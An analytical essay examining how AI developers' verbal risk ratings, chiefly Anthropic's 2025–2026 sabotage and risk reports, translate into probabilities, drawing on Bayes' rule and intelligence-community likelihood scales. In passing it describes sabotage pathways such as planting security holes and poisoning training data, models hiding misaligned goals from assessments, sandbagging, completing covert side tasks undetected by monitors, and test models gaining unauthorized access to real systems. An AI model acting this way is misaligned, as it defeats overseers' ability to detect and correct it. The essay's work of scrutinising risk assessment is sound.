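# Turning verbal safety assurances in AI evaluation reports into probabilities

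## What a probability needs that a verbal assurance leaves out

Companies that build large AI models publish reports on how dangerous those models are, as do outside groups that test the models or check the companies' reasoning. Many of the conclusions are given in words, such as that testers found "no evidence of" a dangerous ability or that a reviewer "cannot rule out" some misuse. A conclusion about a model's safety stated without a number is a verbal assurance, and the number a reader takes it to mean is its implied probability. Converting one to the other is an old problem. In 1964 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, proposed that words such as "probable" should each stand for a fixed range of percentages, and climate scientists later adopted a table of their own.

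The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the risk of catastrophe from "misaligned" actions by the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 (roughly, actions that go against what its developers intended) as "very low but not negligible". Before converting "very low" into a percentage, a reader has to know which event it describes. A probability belongs to an event, which must be defined clearly enough that people who agree on what happened can also agree on whether it counts. For the Claude assessment, the definition of this reference event must specify which harm, from which models, over what period. The event's probability then depends on which safeguards are in force.

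### The reference event

In February Anthropic gave the same rating to sabotage by its own models and to the use of its models by individuals or small groups to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapons. The wording of the rating alone therefore doesn't identify the harm.

The word "sabotage" alone doesn't settle whether the event being assessed is a model's tampering or the catastrophe that might follow. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. It lists eight pathways, such as planting security holes in code or deliberately doing safety research badly, and notes that none is a catastrophe in itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious sabotage has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the chance of a global catastrophe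 by half, from 2% to 3%. Anthropic itself uses a proportional increase of a half as an example of the size it worries about. The possibility of sabotage then adds 10% of one percentage point, or 0.1 points, to the probability of catastrophe. That is a hundredth of the 10% probability of sabotage, and only the smaller figure would comfortably be called "very low".

The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same rating, excludes threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role. The February edition used what Anthropic called the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk", the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, rather than the thresholds in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Four months later, in a policy framework with proposals for legislation,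 Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53, which covers a risk of "significant death, injury, or damage". An accident that killed a few hundred people could well meet the second definition but not the first.

A probability also needs a stated baseline. Anthropic distinguishes the "marginal" risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose from the "absolute" risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. If a would-be poisoner could get the same help from a rival's model, the marginal risk is close to zero however large the absolute risk is. For sabotage, Anthropic believes both risks are "very low but not negligible", which may be true, but two very low probabilities can still differ by a factor of ten.

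A probability needs to specify which models it covers. The February edition covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff can use, but its sabotage rating names Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier pilot report by Anthropic (2025) was more explicit about its limits. The evidence concerned Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, two newer models it had already documented elsewhere. Someone using Haiku 4.5 that autumn therefore could not rely on the rating.

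The Claude sentence gives no time period, and the probability of a harm depends on how long the period is. If a harm has a constant chance of 0.5% each year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, its chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^10, or about 4.9%. The pilot report gives a cutoff date for its evidence, August 20, 2025, but not a window in which the harm would have to occur. A reader could reasonably assume that the window runs until the next report, since Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. Or the window might be the model's working life. Even that could be too short, because two of the eight pathways (leaving security holes for later models to find, and poisoning the data that trains later models) would cause harm through successors, perhaps after Opus 4.6 had gone out of use.

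A probability also needs to specify the safeguards it assumes. The *Sabotage Risk Report* gives two illustrative cases. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and humans closely reviewed all their work, Anthropic would consider the harm "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider the harm "highly plausible". Those phrases span nearly the whole range of probability, and the rating depends on both what the model can do and how people use it. Anthropic's rating of Opus 4.6 relies partly on the company's own monitoring. The company says that its automatic monitors do not cover use by outside customers, and that it knows less about how those customers use the model.

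Including the chance that safeguards fail can raise the estimated probability of harm several times over. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the safeguards work as described and 5% if they do not, and there is a 90% chance that they work. The overall chance of harm is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times the figure for working safeguards. Two people who agree about every fact can therefore state 0.1% and 0.59%, because only the second has included the chance that the safeguards fail.

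With all of this settled, the assurance might concern the chance that, between March 2026 and February 2027, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is a main cause of an event that kills more than a thousand people. The sabotage would have to happen inside Anthropic, under the monitoring in place in February 2026. That chance can be stated as a percentage, though someone would still have to judge whether the sabotage was a "main cause". The question is also much narrower than what most people probably mean when they ask whether the model is safe.

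### The writer's, the reader's and the warranted probability

Even when the event is clearly defined, "the probability behind the words" could mean any of three numbers. The writer's probability is how likely the report's writers think the harm is. The reader's probability is the number a reader attaches to the words. The warranted probability is how likely a reader should think the harm is, given the evidence, how likely the harm was to begin with, and what the evaluator stands to gain from the verdict.

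The verbal assurance in the pilot report does not seem to stand for a definite probability that its authors knew and chose to blur. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the pathways to harm well enough for the report's authors to "reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". There was also no target figure that the risk had to stay under. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the announcement that accompanied the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) said they were not arguing that the company had achieved any level of risk fixed in advance. The assurance may cover several private numbers, or a shared feeling that nobody had turned into a number.

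An outside reviewer's agreement with a verbal rating does little to clarify the probability behind it. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains "very low but not negligible" by quoting Anthropic's claim that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing to catastrophe, but "significant" is also unquantified. METR (2026) again agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6, but added that it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence from after the model's release, and outsiders can't tell whether its probability matched Anthropic's.

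The probability the authors believe, the one a reader infers and the one the reader's evidence warrants can all differ. In an invented example using the narrow event above, Anthropic's authors privately think the chance is 1 in 200 and write "very low but not negligible". A journalist notices "not negligible" and takes the phrase to mean about 1 in 20. The warranted figure for her, since she has little besides that sentence, is 1 in 50. Nobody has lied or been careless. The authors saw test results that the journalist did not, and some of the gap would remain even if she read every page, because Anthropic removed passages from the public version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* that its technical staff could read in full. Here the journalist overestimates the risk, but a reader could as easily underestimate it.

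The 1 in 50 did not come from nowhere, but getting to it takes some arithmetic.

### Odds and Bayes' rule

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). Odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o). For example, 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1:4, and 0.5% is odds of 1:199. When the probability is small, the odds are almost equal to it.

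What makes odds useful is the rule for changing one's mind, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of claim C given evidence E is P(C) × P(E given C) / P(E), and the probability of "not C" given E has the same form. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest part to work out.

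A traveller at a baggage carousel thinks, from experience, that there is a 10% chance her suitcase missed the flight, which is odds of 1:9. Half the bags have come out, in no particular order, and she has not seen hers. The probability of this is 1 if the suitcase missed the flight and 0.5 if it was on the plane. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.5 = 2, the odds become 2:9, and the probability that her bag missed the flight rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If nine bags in ten have come out and hers is still not among them, the ratio (counted from the beginning) is 1 / 0.1 = 10, the odds are 10:9, and the probability is about 53%. Not seeing something is evidence that it is absent, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely it was to have been seen by now if it were there.

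Here, a model is dangerous if the harm in the reference event will occur, and safe if it will not. Suppose the journalist starts with a 4% probability that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 1:24. Suppose also that the company would publish "very low but not negligible" for 90% of safe models and for 45% of dangerous ones, either because its tests miss the danger or because it prefers not to emphasize it. The likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, so her odds fall to 1:48. That is a probability of 1 in 49, close to the 1 in 50 above.

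The authors can start from the same 4% and finish elsewhere, because they update on the tests themselves. A clean set of results that is one eighth as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one takes them from 1:24 to 1:192, or about 0.5%. (How small that ratio can be depends on the detection rate, the chance that an assessment raises an alarm if the danger is really there.)

The journalist's result depended on how much more readily the company would publish the words "very low" about a safe model than about a dangerous one, not on a number assigned to those words. If the company would publish them about 81% of dangerous models instead of 45%, the ratio is 0.9 and she ends at 3.6%, barely below where she started. If it would publish them whether or not the model was dangerous, the ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing. Bayes' rule also doesn't supply the prior. A reader who started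 at 40%, odds of 2:3, and accepted the journalist's original ratio of 0.5 would finish at odds of 1:3, a probability of 25%. The two could agree entirely on how far to trust the company and still disagree by a factor of twelve about the probability of danger.

### Risk as a probability and risk as an expected harm

So far "risk" has meant the chance that something happens. Engineers and insurers often use it to mean expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, then summed. In this sense, an office printer that will almost certainly jam this week is a low risk, because a jam does little harm. A 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills ten people gives 1 expected death, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills a million gives 100. The second accident is a thousand times less likely but a hundred times larger as a risk. A reader therefore can't infer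 from "low risk" that a harm is unlikely, or the reverse.

Both senses appear in the reports. In the February edition, Anthropic defines expected damages this way to explain how it chooses which threats to study, and adds that it sometimes estimates them roughly and sometimes reasons informally. Its ratings could therefore have either sense. It rated the danger from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible", and the danger from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. The novel weapons could be rated higher because they are likelier, or because they are less likely but far worse, since the threat as Anthropic describes it involves damage well beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic concluded from the same ratings that its continued work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", which requires an estimate of the size of the harm as well as its chance.

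The contents list of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the two senses in consecutive claims. The first is that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and the second is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Known misalignment has a probability of one, so "low" can only describe how much damage it is likely to do.

### Readers without expertise

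Most people who act on these ratings are not in a position to resolve these questions, and journalists choose which findings to emphasize. When the August edition came out, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) led with the fact that the company's filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The headline of SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) instead featured a rating, which the company had raised from "very low" to "low". Earlier in the year, the Indian news outlet NDTV had quoted "very low but not negligible" word for word.

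The harm an assurance refers to can be lost when the assurance is retold. SC Media, in a short piece based on another outlet's story, describes Threat Model 1 as catastrophic harm such as biological weapons, and Threat Model 2 as "smaller hazards" such as models tampering with an organisation's systems. Anthropic's own contents list gives the first threat model as misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anyone who used the news story's numbering to look up a threat model in the report would have found the wrong danger.

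Policymakers read these assurances secondhand. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, covers the August rating in its public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). The summary is machine-written, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. Legislators have to decide which harms a law should cover and what developers must disclose about them, so the threshold for "catastrophic" matters more to them than the adjective in front of "risk". A business that buys access to a model has to decide whether to let it write code or send email without anyone checking. The business needs the probability under its own safeguards, but the published rating rests partly on Anthropic's.

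## The wording of published reports, 2025 to 2026

Safety assurances in these reports take four forms. Some use a probability word, such as "very low". Others describe what a search found ("no evidence of"), place a model on one side of a threshold ("does not cross"), or state what the authors would have expected to see if the model were dangerous. Only the probability words describe the chance of the harm itself. Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models as "very low" in October 2025 and "low" in August 2026.

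### Probability words

The February *Risk Report* also rated a fourth risk, automated research (AI speeding up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power, or worse). Anthropic called this risk "very low", without the "but not negligible" it used for sabotage and known weapons. The report's summary table has no percentages. Read literally, the ratings only rank the risks, with "very low" somewhere below "low", the rating for novel weapons. "Not negligible" means that the risk is large enough to deserve attention, which for a catastrophe could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

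Even the order of the terms is unreliable. Just below the table, Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", including the ones it had just rated "very low". In that sentence "low" has to mean "low or lower". By August the company was using "low" for the next step up from "very low", so a reader who sees "low" on its own can't tell which meaning applies.

Small differences in phrasing can also mislead by suggesting a difference in risk. In the pilot sabotage report, Anthropic wrote "not completely negligible" in the summary and "not negligible" in the body. Two days after the company finalized the report, Bowman and colleagues announced it with the phrase "not fully negligible". A scale that gave each phrase its own number would yield three different probabilities, a distinction the authors almost certainly did not intend.

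Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 uses "very low" for the chance of two events that can't be equally likely. The first is that the model has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that it pursues consistently across different situations. The second is that the model commits catastrophic sabotage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of such goals is 2%, and that one in twenty models with such goals would get past the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by that route is then 0.1%. Most people would accept "very low" for either figure, although the first is twenty times the second.

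### Statements about evidence

Anthropic also wrote that its assessment "found no evidence of" such goals in Opus 4.6. Taken literally, this describes only what the testers found, so it would be true if the model had no dangerous goals or if it had them and the testers missed them.

Anthropic evidently knows this, because it doesn't rely on that sentence. It claims that any model trained by its current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals, that the assessment found none in this one, and that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment. It adds that none of these claims is sufficient by itself. The claims fit Bayes' rule closely. "Relatively unlikely" is the prior, the clean assessment is the evidence, and the claim about hiding concerns how often a dangerous model would get the same clean result. But Anthropic gives no number for any of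 them, so a reader can't carry out the calculation.

What a clean result shows depends on how the search was done. One of Anthropic's supporting arguments is that its training tasks are too narrow to teach a model to seek power. The company knew of no crisp definition of "narrow", so it asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score every training environment from 0 to 100. None scored above 18, excluding a small minority where scoring failed to run. Anthropic labelled the score a "likelihood", but 0 stands for "no concern at all" and 100 for "highly concerning", so a score of 18 does not mean an 18% probability. The result also relies on an earlier Claude model to judge the training of a later one.

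Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released with two levels of safeguards, gives similar assurances. Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 (a jailbreak is a way of talking a model past its safeguards). Its monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no long-running strategic deception. Anthropic also notes that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, "did not find" should reassure readers less here than it would for an older model.

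That passage does include a percentage. Monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launching helper programs with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, or fewer than 100 per million. This is how often the monitors saw fairly minor misbehaviour, so it can't be read as the chance of a catastrophe.

### Threshold statements

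Developers also publish lists of capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has one for each of the dangers above. When the company writes that a model has or hasn't reached one of these thresholds, it describes what the model can do, not whether anyone will misuse that ability or would succeed.

Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross" the threshold for novel weapons, which is the ability to substitute for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit. For known weapons, the question is whether a model significantly helps people with only basic technical training. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model had passed this threshold, so it treats the model "conservatively" as having the ability and applies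 the matching safeguards. Readers can infer very little from this precaution about how likely Anthropic thinks a crossing is, because a developer could write the same sentence whether it put the chance at 20% or 90%.

"Cannot rule out" is similarly loose. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic says that its safeguards limit deliberate tampering with training data but that it "cannot rule out" such tampering definitively. This commits the company only to a probability above zero, or to the evidence not having met whatever standard it has for dismissing a danger. A developer that believes there is a 30% chance its model has crossed some line can truthfully write either "we have not determined that the model crossed the threshold" or "we cannot rule out that it did". The second sounds much more alarming, though the probability is the same. The wordings differ in whether the developer assumes safety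 or danger until shown otherwise.

Some thresholds are numerical. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a virology test with images, the threshold was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. For automated research, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. All of these figures measure ability or speed, not the probability of harm.

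In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared to be saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Those objections seem fair, but they also mean that "did not reach the threshold" can depend on a decision about which results to count.

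The thresholds change over time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the August report, notes that the definitions have become more detailed, and that the one for novel weapons now considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help. The meaning of a statement that a model "does not cross" a threshold therefore depends on the version in force at the time. Mowshowitz takes such policies "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects developers to alter or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a plainly risky model had crossed one when technically it has not. If he is right, a threshold statement partly reflects the company's general judgment of the model rather than its test scores.

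### Statements of expectation

The *Sabotage Risk Report* also contains counterfactual statements. Anthropic wrote that if earlier Claude models had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals, "we would likely expect to have seen warning ...". A phrase such as "we would be surprised if" works similarly. The statement about warning signs commits Anthropic to a view of the detection rate, the probability of seeing such signs if the models were misaligned, without estimating how likely misalignment is.

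Saying that evaluators "would expect" to notice danger is useful because it indicates a detection rate, which a reader needs to decide how much the absence of a warning should lower the odds of danger. Suppose safe models never set off a false alarm. If "would expect" means an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous model, the absence of a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2. If it means 95%, the multiplier is 0.05. Two careful people might use "expect" for these different probabilities, so the reader's odds can differ by a factor of four.

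Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, has nearly the same sentence about the preceding models, but without "likely". It's hard to know whether Anthropic meant to express more confidence. But it said it gave this argument from past experience less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases.

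### Anthropic's rating from October 2025 to August 2026

| Date | Models | Rating | Harm under assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Sabotage that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, innocent mistakes included |
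| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Misaligned actions that raise the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes", honest mistakes excluded |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" | Catastrophic harm from misaligned actions, honest mistakes excluded |

The rating rose between February and April even though the reference event, shown in the last column, became narrower. In February Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes work among the possible causes, but in April it left them out. The April update also considered six pathways to harm instead of eight, because only a few outside customers had access to Mythos Preview.

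In the pilot report, Anthropic stated the level of risk separately from its confidence in that level. It judged the risk very low and was "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment. It was only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals and the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. It warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of the main supports for its assessment weakened: the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security.

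Four months later, the report on a more capable model used almost the same words. The risk may have hardly changed, or it may have risen while staying within the range Anthropic calls "very low", and readers can't tell which from the label alone.

The April wording is better because it ranks Mythos Preview's risk as "higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but also its most capable, and staff were letting it work with less supervision. The company had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. Anthropic did not say how much higher the risk was. If the risk for Opus 4.6 was 0.1%, the risk for Mythos Preview might have been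 0.11% or 0.9%.

Anthropic then raised its risk estimate to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report was published on August 14 and covers the period ending July 15.

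Anthropic's reasoning was less direct. In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company breaks the risk into factors, argues claim by claim, and concludes that the risk from the pathways it covers is "very low based on these claims". It then rates the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty", out of "an abundance of caution". In the September system card, Anthropic gives the same explanation and attributes the uncertainty to "recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

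Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two disclosures of unauthorized actions by models during tests. On July 30 the company reported three cases in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Both disclosures came after the report's July 15 cutoff. Anthropic's policy allows a report to include later information but does not guarantee that it will be complete, and at the end of August the company was still analysing the incidents.

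Break-ins during a test raise the uncertainty about sabotage, probably because so much of the argument depends on Anthropic noticing problems. According to Mowshowitz, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. This weakens the argument that "we would expect to have seen warning signs." A reader may therefore trust the arguments for "very low" less, even if they haven't changed.

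### A level of risk and a doubt about it in one word

In February Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "low risk" and added "with substantial uncertainty". In August it included the uncertainty in the risk level itself. Anyone converting "low" into a probability now has to decide how much the word reflects the estimated risk and how much it reflects uncertainty about that estimate.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 5% if they aren't. Before the incidents, the company is 95% sure of its arguments, so the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. Afterwards it is 80% sure, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.08%. If "low" describes the overall risk, the risk roughly tripled, and the Axios headline that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising" was right. If "low" describes the risk assuming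 the arguments are sound, the estimate is still 0.1%, and the new label only adds a safety margin. The phrase "an abundance of caution" suggests a safety margin, but in the system card Anthropic says that it now assesses the risk itself as low "rather than very low".

I think the overall figure is better for making decisions, because the risk people face includes the chance that the arguments are wrong. But it isn't clear that Anthropic meant that figure.

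The August report's last claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where someone tampers with a model to make it harmful, is "low". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the overall rating could not have been below "low", however sure the company was about everything else, because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would have chosen "low" anyway, because he sees enough uncertainty in the arguments to justify it.

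The merged label will also make later changes in wording hard to interpret. If a future report returns to "very low", the models may have become safer, or Anthropic may have finished its investigation and regained its confidence. Outsiders would want to respond differently in each case.

Most of the news coverage was about misalignment, but the other ratings seem to have moved too. In February Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". In September it wrote "low, but still not negligible", and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. For automated research, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, a conclusion that METR (2026) found inadequately supported. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic says that it "continue[s]" to assess this risk as "low". That might be a higher rating carried over from August, or it might be the looser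 "low" that the company used in February to cover "very low" as well.

### Why the developers use words

Anthropic's policy requires the company to assess the risk that remains after safeguards for each danger, and to give an overall rating. The policy would be the natural place for a probability scale, but the sections that set out these duties give no percentages for any level of risk.

Besides the pilot authors' difficulty in agreeing on a precise estimate, the company has given other reasons for not publishing a number. One also explains why Bowman and colleagues called the pilot a risk report instead of a safety case. In engineering, a safety case is usually an argument that a system meets a level of safety set beforehand, and they were not claiming to have met any such level. Without a target to compare it against, a number would have been less useful.

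Anthropic also says in the policy that AI is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks developers for "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, and leaves the form of the argument open. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and responds that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation.

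These are reasonable grounds for not publishing a precise figure, but weaker grounds for publishing no figure at all. If the private estimates of the pilot report's four main authors had run from 0.05% to 1%, they could have printed that range. Readers would have learned more from it than from "very low", even though its ends differ by a factor of twenty. Perhaps the authors had no private estimates. That would be a better defence of using only words, but it would leave unclear what the words were summarizing.

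The policy also commits Anthropic to explaining whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. A reader who values the benefits less than Anthropic does can't redo that comparison from the word "low", because a chance of 1 in 50 and a chance of 1 in 5,000 could lead to opposite answers.

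## Experiments on how people and language models read probability words

Like Anthropic's authors, American intelligence officials once agreed on a phrase without agreeing on a number. In March 1951, intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members, whose figures ranged from 20% to 80%, a sixteenfold difference in odds. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate in five months, and Kent began to wonder whether its members had only seemed to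 agree on the earlier ones too.

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, first attached odds to 11 phrases, but found that they were making finer distinctions than the evidence could support or a reader could notice. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps between certainty and impossibility. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take about 5. They reserved "possible" for important things to which nobody could attach odds, and banned adjectives in front of it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

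The table is weakest at the low end. "Almost certainly not" covers 2% to 12%, but in his own note to readers Kent explains "almost certain Castro will not" as a chance of "five percent or less". The table also has no term for chances between impossibility and 2%, where a developer would presumably want to put a catastrophe it considers very unlikely.

A developer's "cannot rule out" is close to Kent's bare "possible", which gives no odds. But in 2007 the US National Intelligence Council, which produces intelligence estimates, explained that it used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. Readers can therefore infer low odds from the phrase if they follow the Council's convention, but not if they follow Kent's.

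In Kent's vocabulary, "we believe" and "likely" each stood for about 75%. He noticed that a writer who combines them in "we believe it likely" almost always still means 75%, although the literal reading is 56% (75% of 75%). He advised taking the odds from "likely" and ignoring the verb. Anthropic's statement that it "would likely expect" to have seen warning signs also combines two hedges. On Kent's numbers, a literal reader would infer a detection rate of 56%, when the writer may have meant 75%.

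Some of Kent's colleagues pasted the table on their office walls, and others laughed at it. He took most seriously the opponents he called "poets", who thought that a writer on such matters could convey only a general sense. Kent conceded that there were probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully someone wrote it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the editors who later republished his essay noted that his efforts "did not prevail".

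### The scales now in use

They have largely prevailed since. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues a directive to all the intelligence agencies called *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203. It requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from a fixed list of terms, each with a range of percentages. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which PHIA explains to the public in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Climate scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use their own scale, from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

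| Scale | Lowest step | Next step up | Next again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5 | probably not: 30%, give or take 10 | chances about even: 50%, give or take 10 |
| ODNI (ICD 203) | almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% |
| PHIA yardstick | remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | highly unlikely: about 10–20% | unlikely: about 25–35% |
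| IPCC | exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | extremely unlikely: 0–5% | very unlikely: 0–10% |

The scales disagree about the words nearest to Anthropic's. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for a chance of 5% to 20%, while the IPCC uses it for a chance of at most 10%. An event with a 3% chance is therefore "very unlikely" in a climate report and "remote" in an American intelligence report. The American and British ranges do not overlap, but the IPCC's ranges for these words all start at zero, so each term sets only an upper limit. GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports for lay readers, notes that "extremely unlikely" is an additional IPCC term, for use where appropriate.

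The main defect of these scales for judging AI catastrophes is that their lowest categories are far too wide. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both a 5% and a 1 in 10,000 probability of the same accident, although the expected toll is 500 times higher at 5%. The IPCC's lowest category is narrower, but "exceptionally unlikely" still covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for a 1 in 10,000 risk.

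These scales suit the questions their users usually face. R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) cites an example from the IPCC's 2021 assessment, that the world's land and oceans are "very unlikely" to turn from absorbing carbon to releasing it by 2100. The difference between 4% and 0.04% rarely matters for such questions. It does matter to disaster planners, who work with much smaller probabilities. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a national risk assessment that includes a hazard if it has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. The Inquiry also published a security risk assessment that generally uses a threshold of 1 in 100,000 in the next year. The top of the yardstick's lowest step is a thousand times the first threshold and five thousand times the second.

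Both assessments waive the numerical minimum for deliberate attacks if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and the capability to carry one out. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the government scores the likelihood of malicious risks using the PHIA yardstick. British planners therefore use this coarse scale for the risks most like the misuse of an AI model.

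None of the scales includes "very low" as a term for likelihood. The IPCC uses it as the lowest level on a separate confidence scale, which describes the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, so there it means that the evidence is weak. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them, and PHIA rates the two separately. In August, Anthropic combined the two by moving to a higher likelihood word to reflect weaker confidence.

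### How far people's numbers differ

A word scale records the meanings its authors intend. To learn how readers interpret the words, psychologists and others have mostly asked them for numbers. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, and much disagreement on other expressions. In *How Probable is Probable?* (1982), Ruth Beyth-Marom asked professional forecasters, whose job was to put odds on events, to translate 30 expressions into numbers, and their answers also differed widely.

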